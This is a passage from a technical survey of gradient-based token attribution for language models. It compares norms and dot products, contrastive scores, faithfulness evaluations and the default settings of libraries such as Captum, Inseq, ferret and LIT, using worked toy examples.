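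GlobEnc reached rank correlations of .77 on SST-2, .78 on MNLI and .72 on a hate-speech dataset. Raw attention weights combined across layers gave −.11, −.06 and .12. These figures measure agreement with one reduction, the norm of the product, so any faults in that reduction affect them. If the norm favours words with long embeddings, a method can score well partly by favouring the same words. Input embedding length is unlikely to fully explain GlobEnc's results, because its first layer alone had a correlation of −.47 on SST-2 and the agreement appeared only in deeper layers.

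Using a different reference can change how well a method appears to perform. An earlier way of combining attention weights, which assumes that each token's vector keeps half of its own content at every layer, had a correlation of −.24 on SST-2 in this study. The researchers who introduced it had reported .14 on the same task, using the sum of the gradient's entries as the reference and a smaller version of BERT as the model. Modarressi and colleagues changed both the reference and the model, so it is unclear from the two figures how much of the difference came from the reduction.

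## Why one next word and not another: contrastive scores for language models, 2022 to 2026

Most of the tests so far used classifiers with a few classes. A language model that generates text picks its next token from tens of thousands, so a single score per token combines several reasons for the choice. Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". The next word has to end in "-ing", suit a dog and name something a person might want to stop. Yin and Neubig (2022, *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*) found that gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction. Here that token is "from", which explains the "-ing" but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

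Contrastive scores explain why a model produced one word, the target, instead of another, the foil, which the researcher picks. When the target is "barking", the scores highlight "dog" if the foil is "crying" and "stop" if the foil is "walking". The method also works for translation. When a model translates "it" as the French "il" in a sentence about a new vase, the plain score highlights the English word "vase". With "elle" as the foil, the score also highlights "nouveau vase", the masculine French phrase that rules out "elle".

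### One gradient for two words

Write $f_t$ for the logit of the target and $f_a$ for the logit of the foil. The contrastive gradient of token *i* is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\partial (f_t - f_a)}{\partial e_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial e_{ij}} - \frac{\partial f_a}{\partial e_{ij}}.$$

Yin and Neubig reduce the contrastive gradient $c_i$ to one score per token with either the L1 norm, $\sum_j |c_{ij}|$, or the dot product with the token's embedding, $\sum_j c_{ij}e_{ij}$. The difference between two logits is a natural quantity to explain because the softmax makes it equal to the log-odds of the two words, $\log(p_t/p_a) = f_t - f_a$. The logits of all the other words cancel out.

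The following numbers are invented to show how the two reductions behave:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient for "barking" | Gradient for "crying" | Difference | L1 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | (1.25, 0.75) | (−0.75, −0.5) | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| dog | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.25) | (−0.5, 0.75) | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| from | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 0.9) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

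For "barking" alone, "from" has the highest dot product, 4.0, compared with 2.5 for "dog" and 0.75 for "stop". But "from" supports "crying" almost as strongly, so subtracting its score for "crying" removes most of its score for "barking", and "dog" becomes the main reason for choosing "barking" over "crying".

If we swap the two words and ask why the model would say "crying" instead of "barking", every entry of the difference changes sign. The dot products become 1.25 for "stop", −1.0 for "dog" and −0.1 for "from", while the L1 norms stay at 1.25, 1.25 and 0.1. The norm measures how much a small change at that position could affect the choice, and a step that raises the odds of "barking" raises the odds of "crying" by the same amount when taken in the opposite direction. In the table, "stop" and "dog" therefore have equal norms even though "stop" favours "crying" and "dog" favours "barking".

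A researcher can also compute the dot product separately for each candidate next word and subtract later, which does not work with the norm. For "dog", the contrastive dot product is the one for "barking" minus the one for "crying", 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. The L1 norms for the same two words differ by 0.25 (1.5 − 1.25), but the L1 norm of the contrastive gradient is 1.25.

### Finding the word that decides the grammar

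Yin and Neubig tested the scores on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the target is "themselves", the foil is "herself", and the deciding word, which determines which of the two is grammatical, is "teenagers". They wrote rules to find the deciding word in 11 sets of pairs. They ranked the tokens before the target from highest to lowest score and recorded the reciprocal of the deciding word's rank, which is 1 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes fourth.

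The table shows the average reciprocal rank for contrastive scores on GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Where a type of grammar covers several sets, the figure is their average.

| What the choice depends on | GPT-2, L1 norm | GPT-2, dot product | GPT-2, random | GPT-Neo, L1 norm | GPT-Neo, dot product | GPT-Neo, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun before a pronoun (2 sets) | .74 | .83 | .73 | .79 | .76 | .76 |
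| Verb that needs a living subject (1) | .75 | .41 | .38 | .72 | .41 | .38 |
| Determiner before a noun (4) | .33 | .51 | .42 | .28 | .35 | .43 |
| "Even" before "often" or "ever" (1) | .79 | .76 | .60 | .81 | .75 | .63 |
| Subject before a verb (3) | .79 | .79 | .70 | .79 | .74 | .69 |
| All 11 sets | .61 | .66 | .57 | .60 | .57 | .57 |

Random scores do well because many of these sentences have only two or three words before the target. The dot product beat the norm on 7 of the 11 sets with GPT-2 and on 5 with GPT-Neo. With GPT-Neo, its average was no better than random. Its advantage over the norm came mostly from the determiner sets, with sentences such as "Craig explored that grocery store", where "that" rules out "stores". The norm was a weak baseline on those sets, scoring worse than random with both models.

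Contrastive scores helped most when the deciding word was far from the target, but they could also do worse than ordinary scores. In two of the determiner sets, the determiner comes directly before the target, and GPT-2's ordinary dot product ranked it first nearly every time (.98). The contrastive dot product reached only .60 and .51. The ordinary score tends to favour the last token anyway, so its near-perfect result is probably due largely to position.

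### What readers gain from a signed score

Yin and Neubig also asked whether the scores help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning read the start of a sentence and guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Half of GPT-2's choices were correct. The students gave 4,000 answers, some without seeing an explanation and others after seeing the tokens coloured red or blue according to the sign of their scores.

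Without an explanation, the students guessed right 61.4% of the time. The ordinary dot product raised this to 64.0% and the contrastive one to 65.6%. Scores from zeroing each token in turn gave 63.1%, or 64.6% in the contrastive version. A statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs estimated a small gain from contrast, 1.5 percentage points (p = .050). When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students guessed right only 52.3% of the time even with the contrastive dot product, close to the 50% expected by chance.

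The researchers left gradient norms out of this study, partly because norms give no direction and partly because norms had been worse at identifying the deciding words. This was sensible for GPT-2, but the study can't show whether the sign was what helped the students. Comparing signed colours with the same scores in a single colour would have shown that.

### A reversal on the same sentences

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, repeated the test with contrastive L1 norms and dot products on several models. They kept nine of the BLiMP sets and dropped two on subject-verb agreement, because in a sentence like "Many people have hidden away" both "many" and "people" reveal the subject's number. They added longer sentences with other nouns between the subject and its verb, and a set on names with sentences such as "After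 Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", which the model should continue with "Evelyn".

The norm did better than the dot product on 9 of the 14 sets with GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and on 10 with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. The dot product did better on all four determiner sets with both models, and the norm again did worse than random on them. On the long agreement sentences, the norm averaged .45 with GPT-2 Small and .50 with GPT-2 XL, while the dot product averaged .29 and .33 and random scores averaged about .28.

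The norm and the dot product differed most on the names. The norm scored .86 on GPT-2 Small and .83 on GPT-2 XL, so it usually ranked the right name first. The dot product scored .11 and .13, about half the random score of .24. It ranked the right name near the bottom more often than chance would, probably because the name had a large score with the wrong sign, as the planted tokens on BERT seemed to have. Ferrando and colleagues didn't report the signs, so this is an inference.

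The paper's own method, ALTI-Logit, also gives signed scores, and on the same sentences it ranked the right name first every time on both models. It adds up how much each token's vectors raise or lower the logit difference at each layer. The dot product's failure must therefore come from estimating the effect with a single gradient, rather than from using signed scores. The norm still beat ALTI-Logit on the verbs that need a living subject and on the sentences with "even".

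The two studies disagree about the reductions, and the disagreement is hard to attribute to the models. Yin and Neubig describe their GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion parameters, but their norm results match the 2023 study's results for GPT-2 Small set by set. On the nine sets that both studies used, the averages are the same for the norm (.55), zeroing the tokens (.63) and random scores (.51), but the dot product averages .61 in the 2022 study and .48 in the 2023 study. The dot product therefore beats the norm only in the 2022 study, although both studies apparently used the same model and sentences.

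The two studies must compute the dot product differently. As with BERT, it depends on whether one multiplies the gradient by the word embedding alone or by its sum with the position embedding, while the norm is the same either way. A different choice in each study would fit the pattern, although neither paper discusses the choice.

### Rewriting the text to change the prediction

Agreement with grammar rules tests plausibility as much as faithfulness, since a model could rely on words other than those the rules pick out. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured faithfulness on Gemma-2b, a decoder with about 2 billion parameters. The methods they tested included the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the dot product, all computed from the contrastive gradient, using the label with the second-highest logit as the foil.

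They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill the gaps that masking leaves in a text. Its training texts had random tokens masked and were each paired with a label, so it learned to complete a text to fit a given label. To test a score, they masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and had the editor fill the gaps so that the text fit the foil. If Gemma's prediction didn't change, they masked 20%, and so on up to 50%. A score is better if the prediction flips after fewer changes.

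The experiment used 200 texts from each of three datasets, three editors, and two versions of Gemma. One version had been fine-tuned on each task, and the other was the general instruction-tuned model. The table gives the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over the editors. A text whose prediction never flips counts as 50, so figures around 45 mean that few predictions changed.

| Version of Gemma and dataset | L1 norm | L2 norm | Dot product | Random order |
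|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, SST-2 | 33.5 | 33.9 | 41.0 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned, IMDB | 30.6 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuned, AG News | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.3 | 44.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | 41.2 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 44.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, IMDB | 42.8 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, AG News | 44.5 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model's sentiment tasks, the two norms did clearly better than the dot product and almost equally well as each other. On SST-2, changing the tokens with the highest L1 norms flipped 68% of the fine-tuned model's predictions, compared with 32% for the dot product and 22% for random tokens. On AG News, which has four news topics, no reduction was much better than random order.

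The dot product's advantage on IMDB with the instruction-tuned model is less certain. With the two smaller editors, the dot product flipped 38.5% and 36.5% of the predictions, and the L1 norm flipped 37.5% and 36.0%. With the largest editor, the dot product flipped 62% and the L1 norm 44%, but random tokens flipped 55.5%. With 200 texts, a flip rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the dot product and random tokens are within two standard errors of each other.

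The result on the fine-tuned model is surprising because scores with the correct sign should do better on this test. Changing a word that already favours the foil is a poor choice, and a norm can't exclude such words. Layer normalisation as in BERT can't be the reason, since decoders that normalise inside each block don't force the dot product to zero. Most likely, a single gradient is a poor estimate of a whole token's effect in this model. Integrated gradients should have helped with that, but did no better than random order on SST-2. The researchers used only five steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300.

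The study also shows that tests that delete tokens can mislead about reductions. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as unusual if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. When they deleted the tokens with the highest dot products from SST-2 sentences, 84% of the results were unusual for the instruction-tuned model. The share was 20% when they used L1 norms to choose the tokens and 22% when they used L2 norms. A deletion test on that model would therefore compare the reductions on texts that differ greatly in how unnatural they are. With the editors, the share was between 1% and 8% for all three reductions.

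### Larger models in 2026

GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, is the largest model in these comparisons. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, evaluated attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their gradient baselines were the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They used the default settings of the Inseq software library for these baselines, except for the number of steps in integrated gradients. They don't name the reduction used for any baseline or compare reductions, and their scores explain the produced token without contrasting it with a foil.

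Their main subject, the number of tokens a test keeps, still matters for reductions. In the kind of test they correct, a token's score is the probability of keeping its embedding, and the test replaces dropped embeddings with zeros. If keeping high-scoring tokens preserves the model's output, the scores count as faithful. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and the gradient baselines about 20, which gave random scores an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

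Reductions that rank tokens identically can differ in the same way. Suppose a text's three tokens have L2 norms of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 after division by the largest. The test keeps two tokens on average. With the squared norms, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, it keeps only 1.5 on average, although the ranking is the same. Huang and Chan fix the expected share of kept tokens in advance and raise every score to the power α that produces that share. Squaring then makes no difference, because $(s^2)^{\alpha/2} = s^{\alpha}$.

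On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over five datasets, the plain gradient scored .603 for keeping the important tokens and .385 for removing them. Gradient times input scored .595 and .372, and a random baseline scored .510 and .377. Higher is better on both tests, so multiplying by the input didn't help, and gradient times input was slightly worse than random on removal. The two methods were also nearly level on Mistral in an ordinary deletion test, where the plain gradient scored .259, gradient times input .260 and random order .238. The gradient norm and the norm of the product were similarly close on BERT. These near-ties would make sense if the library reduced both baselines with a norm, but the results alone can't confirm that.

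Huang and Chan do specify the reduction for their method, Grad-ELLM, which works on attention layers instead of input embeddings. For each token, it multiplies the gradient by the token's value vector (the information that attention passes on), weights the products by a measure of attention, sums the signed results over the dimensions, and replaces negative sums with zero. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the removal measure, .420 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but not on the measure that keeps tokens. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers separately for each model and dataset by performance on these measures, which gave Grad-ELLM an advantage over baselines with fixed settings.

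### Two uses of the sign

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, posed a contrastive medical question. They gave four models eight measurements for each of 768 patients and asked whether the patient's diabetes risk was HIGH or LOW. They studied how the answer changes when the prompt states the relative cost of missing a patient and of raising a false alarm.

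Their token score is the dot product of a token's vector at a chosen layer and the gradient of log *p*(HIGH) − log *p*(LOW). Tokens with positive scores push towards HIGH, and those with negative scores push towards LOW. In Llama-3.1-70B, tokens such as "148" and "diabetes" pushed towards HIGH when the prompt did not mention costs. When the prompt said that the two errors were equally costly, the same tokens shifted towards LOW. A norm could have shown that the strength of their influence changed, but not its direction.

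The models' answers moved the same way. The added sentence lowered the log-odds of HIGH by a median of 1.125 per patient in Llama-3.1-70B and by 0.25 to 0.375 in the three smaller models. This only weakly supports the signs of the scores, because many tokens changed at once and Liu and colleagues did not remove any of them. They state that their findings are not causal. The choice of layer also limits what a score shows about a word. By the middle layers, a token's vector contains information from the tokens before it, so the score for "148" at layer 29 may partly reflect the words before the number. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final position, so the other tokens' scores almost vanish there.

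In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used signed scores to compare 239 language models on the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For each answer option, they scored every question token by taking the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the option's log-probability. Because the dot product is linear, subtracting a token's score for one option from its score for another gives the contrastive score for that pair.

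Models split words into tokens differently, so the researchers divided each token's score evenly among its characters, then summed the character scores within each word. This preserves the total of the signed scores. Norms would be harder to compare, because a word that is one token in one model and three in another would collect one norm in the first model and three in the second. The researchers then used a random projection to compress each model's word scores into a short vector.

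These vectors predicted whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other, with 86.7% accuracy on 135 pairs, compared with 81.5% for the best competing method. They also predicted benchmark scores with rank correlations of .82 to .89. So the dot products contain stable information about a model, but that doesn't make them faithful. A fine-tuned model usually inherits most of its embedding table from its base model, and the dot product includes the embedding, so related models could have similar dot products even if their gradients were uninformative.

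Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically test other attribution methods, and they report no comparison with a norm. They prove that small changes in a model's parameters cause only small changes in its vector, provided that the gradients change smoothly. The same argument holds for the L2 norm, because the lengths of two gradients can't differ by more than the length of their difference, so the proof is no reason to prefer the dot product.

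### When a sign can be trusted

In a language model, the sign of a token's score has a definite meaning only if the researcher names both words being compared. In the same sentence, "stop" may favour "barking" over "walking" but "crying" over "barking", so calling it evidence for "barking" without naming the alternative is ambiguous. The ordinary score for "barking" also has a sign, but it leaves out the competing logits, as it did in the five-class sentiment tests.

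The sign of a contrastive score can still be wrong, even though naming both words makes it meaningful. The 2022 grammar tests can be used to check it, because the deciding word favours the target by design and its score should be positive. Yin and Neubig report the average score of the deciding words in each set. They also set those words' embeddings to zero and report the average change in the difference between the two outputs. Zeroing gave a positive average in all 11 sets with both models, while the average dot product was positive in 10 sets with GPT-2 but in only 5 with GPT-Neo.

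On GPT-Neo, the dot product had the wrong average sign in both pronoun sets and all four determiner sets. A reader of the coloured text would have concluded that "those" made GPT-Neo less likely to choose "guys" over "guy", while removing "those" showed the reverse. The contrastive norm can't mislead in this way because it has no sign. The averages don't show how many individual sentences had the wrong sign, and only the signs of the dot product and removal scores are comparable because the two methods use different scales.

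The same check can show whether a few specific tokens raise or lower the log-odds. It means zeroing each token, running the model once more, and seeing whether the log-odds move the way the score predicts. Zeroing can fail too, as it did for Arras and colleagues on subtraction, where the networks had never seen a missing number. Replacing the token with a plausible alternative, as the editors do for Gemma, avoids the empty position but adds the effect of the new word.

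The ranking then depends on how negative scores are treated. In the invented example, the dot products are −1.25 for "stop", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "from". Sorting by value gives "dog", "from", "stop", which is useful for finding what led the model to say "barking" instead of "crying". Sorting by absolute value gives "stop", "dog", "from", which is useful for finding which words the choice depended on. Grad-ELLM replaces negative scores with zero, which keeps "dog" ahead of "from" but makes "stop" look as if it had no effect.

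Yin and Neubig (2022) sort words by signed score, so a deciding word whose score is large but has the wrong sign comes last. This may be why the dot product did worse than random on GPT-Neo's determiner sets. Sorting by absolute value might have recovered some of those words, as it did for the signed dot product in the masking test on IMDB reviews, but Yin and Neubig didn't try it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh don't say which order they used. If they sorted by absolute value, the editor also had to rewrite words that already favoured the foil, and the dot product lost the one advantage its sign could have given it.

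## What attribution software returns by default

Many researchers compute attributions with a library, so the library's default often determines which reduction they report. Captum is a general attribution library for PyTorch. Inseq and ferret both use Captum to compute gradients. Inseq is for models that generate text, and ferret is mainly for text classifiers. The *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, formerly the Language Interpretability Tool, is from Google's PAIR research group and displays scores in a browser.

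The table gives the defaults in Captum's source code as of March and April 2026, Inseq's documentation as of September 2025, ferret's development code as of June 2026, and LIT's documentation as of October 2025 and April 2026. The newest Inseq release in a June 2026 listing was 0.6.0.

| Tool | Method name | Reduction | Signed? | Rescaling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Saliency | none; absolute value of every gradient entry | no | none |
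| Captum | InputXGradient, IntegratedGradients | none; one product per dimension | yes | none |
| Captum's language-model wrapper | LayerGradientXActivation, LayerIntegratedGradients | sum over dimensions | yes | colours only, by the largest absolute score |
| Inseq | saliency | L2 norm | no | scores for each generated token add up to 1 |
| Inseq | input_x_gradient, integrated_gradients | L2 norm of the products | no | scores for each generated token add up to 1 |
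| ferret | Gradient (x Input), Integrated Gradient (x Input) | sum over dimensions | yes | none in the explainer code |
| ferret | Gradient, with multiplication switched off | L1 norm | no | none in the explainer code |
| LIT | Grad L2 Norm | L2 norm | no | to a range from 0 to 1 |
| LIT | Grad · Input | dot product | yes | to a range from −1 to 1 |
| LIT | Integrated Gradients | one signed score; formula not documented | yes | to a range from −1 to 1 |

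### Absolute values before the reduction

Captum's Saliency method returns one number for every embedding dimension of every token. These numbers are absolute values unless the user passes `abs=False`. The user then has to reduce them to one score per token. Summing over a token's dimensions gives the L1 norm, and averaging gives the mean of absolute values. Averaging the gradients from a hand-written backward pass gives the signed mean instead, which may be how papers came to use "mean" for two different scores.

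The absolute values also affect libraries that call Captum. When a user switches off multiplication by the input, ferret calls Saliency and sums the result over the dimensions. The score is the L1 norm because the entries are already non-negative, although the code looks like a signed sum. ferret's integrated gradients have the same switch, but their sum is signed because Captum doesn't take absolute values for that method. In the toy review "the superb dull film", the gradient for "the" is (2, −2). With multiplication off, ferret's plain gradient gives "the" a score of 4.0, the highest in the review, and its integrated gradients give it 0.

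Inseq also calls Captum's Saliency, which returns absolute values. By default, Inseq takes the L2 norm, which the absolute values don't affect. Users can instead choose the mean, maximum, minimum, sum, product, a norm of a different order, or the entry with the largest absolute value. Before rescaling, the sum gives the dot product for the method "input_x_gradient" but the L1 norm for "saliency", because Captum has already taken absolute values.

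### Sum or norm

The tools reduce gradient times input to one score per token in different ways. ferret sums the products, which gives the dot-product score. Because ferret passes word embeddings to the model and BERT adds the position embeddings afterwards, the score uses the word embedding alone. If the earlier derivation about layer normalisation is right, this score is a poor guide to a word's contribution in BERT.

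Captum's wrapper for language models also sums over the embedding dimensions, and a comment in its code cites code from an author of integrated gradients as justification. The wrapper doesn't accept the plain gradient. It computes scores for the log-probability of one output token at a time, then adds up each prompt token's scores over the whole answer. This is valid for the dot product because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. But in a two-token answer, a prompt token that scores 1 for the first output token and −1 for the second gets a total of 0. Captum can plot the scores for each output token separately, which shows both effects.

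Inseq also summed by default until version 0.3.3, which, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, replaced a signed sum divided by the norm of all the token scores with the L2 norm, rescaled so that the scores total 1. In the toy review, the old default for gradient times input gives 0.79 to "superb", −0.53 to "dull", 0 to "the" and 0.32 to "film". The new default gives them 0.18, 0.26, 0.46 and 0.10. Upgrading therefore moves "the" from 0 to the highest score, although the model and the gradient are the same. A description in the Inseq source code still refers to the old sum, but the class for gradient methods sets the L2 norm.

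The release notes cite the planted-token experiments by Bastings and colleagues as the reason for the change. Those experiments applied norms only to the plain gradient, while Inseq also applies its new default to gradient times input and integrated gradients. The 2020 comparison by Atanasova and colleagues is better evidence for the norm of the product.

Inseq's default may also explain why the plain gradient and gradient times input nearly tied in Huang and Chan's study, which used the library's default settings. If so, the study did not test the dot product.

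For integrated gradients, Inseq can also report a convergence delta, Captum's measure of how far the attributions are from adding up to the change in the output. Captum computes it from the signed values, before Inseq takes the norm. A delta near zero therefore suggests that the integration used enough steps, but the displayed scores still add up to 1, not to the change in the output.

### Which output the tool explains

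The defaults also differ in which output they differentiate. Captum's `target` argument selects a single number from the model's output, and its language-model wrapper always uses the log-probability. Inseq uses the probability of the generated token. Its built-in contrastive option, based on Yin and Neubig's work, differentiates a difference in probabilities rather than logits. A difference in probabilities also depends on the logits of all the other words, so the two versions can rank tokens differently.

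ferret's two gradient explainers use the logit of class 1 unless the caller names another class. Suppose class 1 is "positive" and a model labels a review negative because of the word "dull". With the default class, "dull" gets a negative score, although it is the main reason for the prediction. A user who assumes that the scores explain the predicted class would read every sign the wrong way round.

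In LIT, whoever connects the model chooses which class to explain. LIT's *Components and Features* describes the predicted class as typical for classifiers, and users can select another class in the interface.

### The same review in four tools

The next table applies the defaults to the toy review, assuming every tool differentiates the model's score directly. The LIT rows also assume division by the largest absolute score, since the documentation gives only the range.

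| Tool and method | superb | dull | the | film | Strongest highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, Saliency | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 2, 2 | 1.2, 0 | depends on the user's reduction |
| Captum's wrapper, gradient times activation | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | superb |
| Inseq, saliency | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.21 | the |
| Inseq, input_x_gradient | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.10 | the |
| ferret, gradient times input | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | superb |
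| LIT, Grad L2 Norm | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.42 | the |
| LIT, Grad · Input | 1.00 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.40 | superb |

In Inseq, "gradient times input" ranks "the" as the most important word and "film" as the least. In ferret, the same method leaves "the" blank and marks "dull" as evidence against a positive review. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give the same rows here as gradient times input.

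LIT is the only one of the four that shows a norm and a dot product side by side as separate methods. It colours norms in shades of purple and signed scores from red (negative) to green (positive). The colours should stop people from reading a norm as support for the prediction, but LIT's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* makes this mistake. In a negative film review, "actress" and "her" score high by the L2 norm and by integrated gradients. The tutorial says both scores show that the words make the model more sure of its prediction, although only integrated gradients can show that. LIME gave the two words small negative scores. Changing them to "actor" and "his" barely moved the model's confidence, so the choice of gender mattered little to this prediction.

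In a second example from the tutorial, the model labels "a sometimes tedious film" negative. When "exciting" replaces "tedious", the model labels the sentence positive with high confidence. The signed scores change substantially, but the L2 norms hardly change.

The tutorial advises against relying on Grad · Input for models other than LSTMs, and shows a sentence where its scores have the opposite sign from the other methods' scores. This fits the planted-token results on BERT. Google's walkthrough for explaining its Gemma language models also uses the L2 norm, citing its simplicity and its good results in classification and other settings. For integrated gradients, LIT lets the user choose from 5 to 100 steps. The minimum is well below the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

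### Rescaling scores of mixed sign

Dividing every score by the same positive number changes neither the ranking nor the signs. Norms are never negative, so their total is a safe divisor, and each result is a token's share of that total. The total of signed scores can be small or negative. The dot products in the toy review add up to 1.1, so dividing by their total gives 1.36 for "superb" and −0.91 for "dull". The results for all the tokens add up to 1, but they are not shares, since "superb" has 136% of the total.

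The problem gets much worse if "superb" scores 0.3 instead of 1.5. The total is then −0.1, and dividing by it gives −3 for "superb", 10 for "dull", 0 for "the" and −6 for "film". "Dull", the only word that counts against a positive review, now appears to support it most strongly.

Dividing by the total of the absolute values avoids this. For the original scores this total is 3.1, and the results are 0.48, −0.32, 0 and 0.19. Dividing by the largest absolute value is also safe, and gives 1, −0.67, 0 and 0.40. Dividing by the largest signed value is unsafe because if every score is negative, the divisor is negative too and all the signs flip.

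Rescaling the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 preserves the ranking but moves the zero point. "Dull" gets 0, "the" gets 0.4, "film" gets 0.64 and "superb" gets 1. A heatmap would then colour "the", which contributes nothing, and leave "dull" blank. Captum's plot avoids this by fixing zero at the middle of the colour scale.

Even with a safe divisor, rescaling hides how large the scores were. If layer normalisation pushes all the dot products in a text close to zero, rescaling stretches them, along with any rounding errors, across the full colour range. One extreme token instead shrinks the other scores. If a fifth token in the toy review had a dot product of 15, dividing by the largest score would reduce "superb" from 1 to 0.1.

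Scores also depend on which tokens are divided by the same total. Inseq rescales the scores for each generated token separately, so a word that barely depends on the prompt gets as much colour in total as one that depends on it heavily. Captum uses one colour scale for the whole answer, so the scores for the word that barely depends on the prompt would look pale. If a user asks Inseq to score the words a translation model has already generated as well as the source sentence, both groups share one total. When the two groups have the same total norm, every source word's score is halved.

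### What to report

To let others reproduce token scores, a paper has to state six things:

- The target, meaning the class or token that the scores explain and whether the gradient is that of its logit, probability or log-probability. A contrastive score also needs the foil.
- The layer, meaning the vector at which the gradient is taken. This could be the word embedding alone, its sum with the position embedding, or the output of a later layer.
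- Whether the gradient is multiplied by the embedding. Integrated gradients also need the baseline and the number of steps. ferret's default baseline, for example, is a row of padding tokens between the text's own opening and closing markers, whereas LIT's tutorial describes a zero vector as typical.
- The reduction, written as a formula, because papers use "mean" and "L2 norm" for more than one score.
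- Whether absolute values are taken, and whether this happens before or after summing over the dimensions.
- The rescaling, including the divisor and the tokens that share it.

The paper should also give the library's version, because Inseq has changed its default. If the scores are for whole words, readers need to know how the scores for the pieces of each word were combined. When Inseq merges neighbouring tokens, it keeps the score with the largest absolute value by default, so pieces with scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7, whereas adding them would give −0.3.

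Documentation is sometimes ambiguous on these points. Interpreto, another attribution library, describes its reduction for the plain gradient as "e.g., via norm with the embedding", which could mean the norm of the gradient or the norm of its product with the embedding. A user can check by running the tool on a small linear model with known weights. In the toy review, "film" scores 1.20 by the L2 norm of the gradient and 0.60 by the norm of the product, or 0.21 and 0.10 if the tool divides each score by the total.
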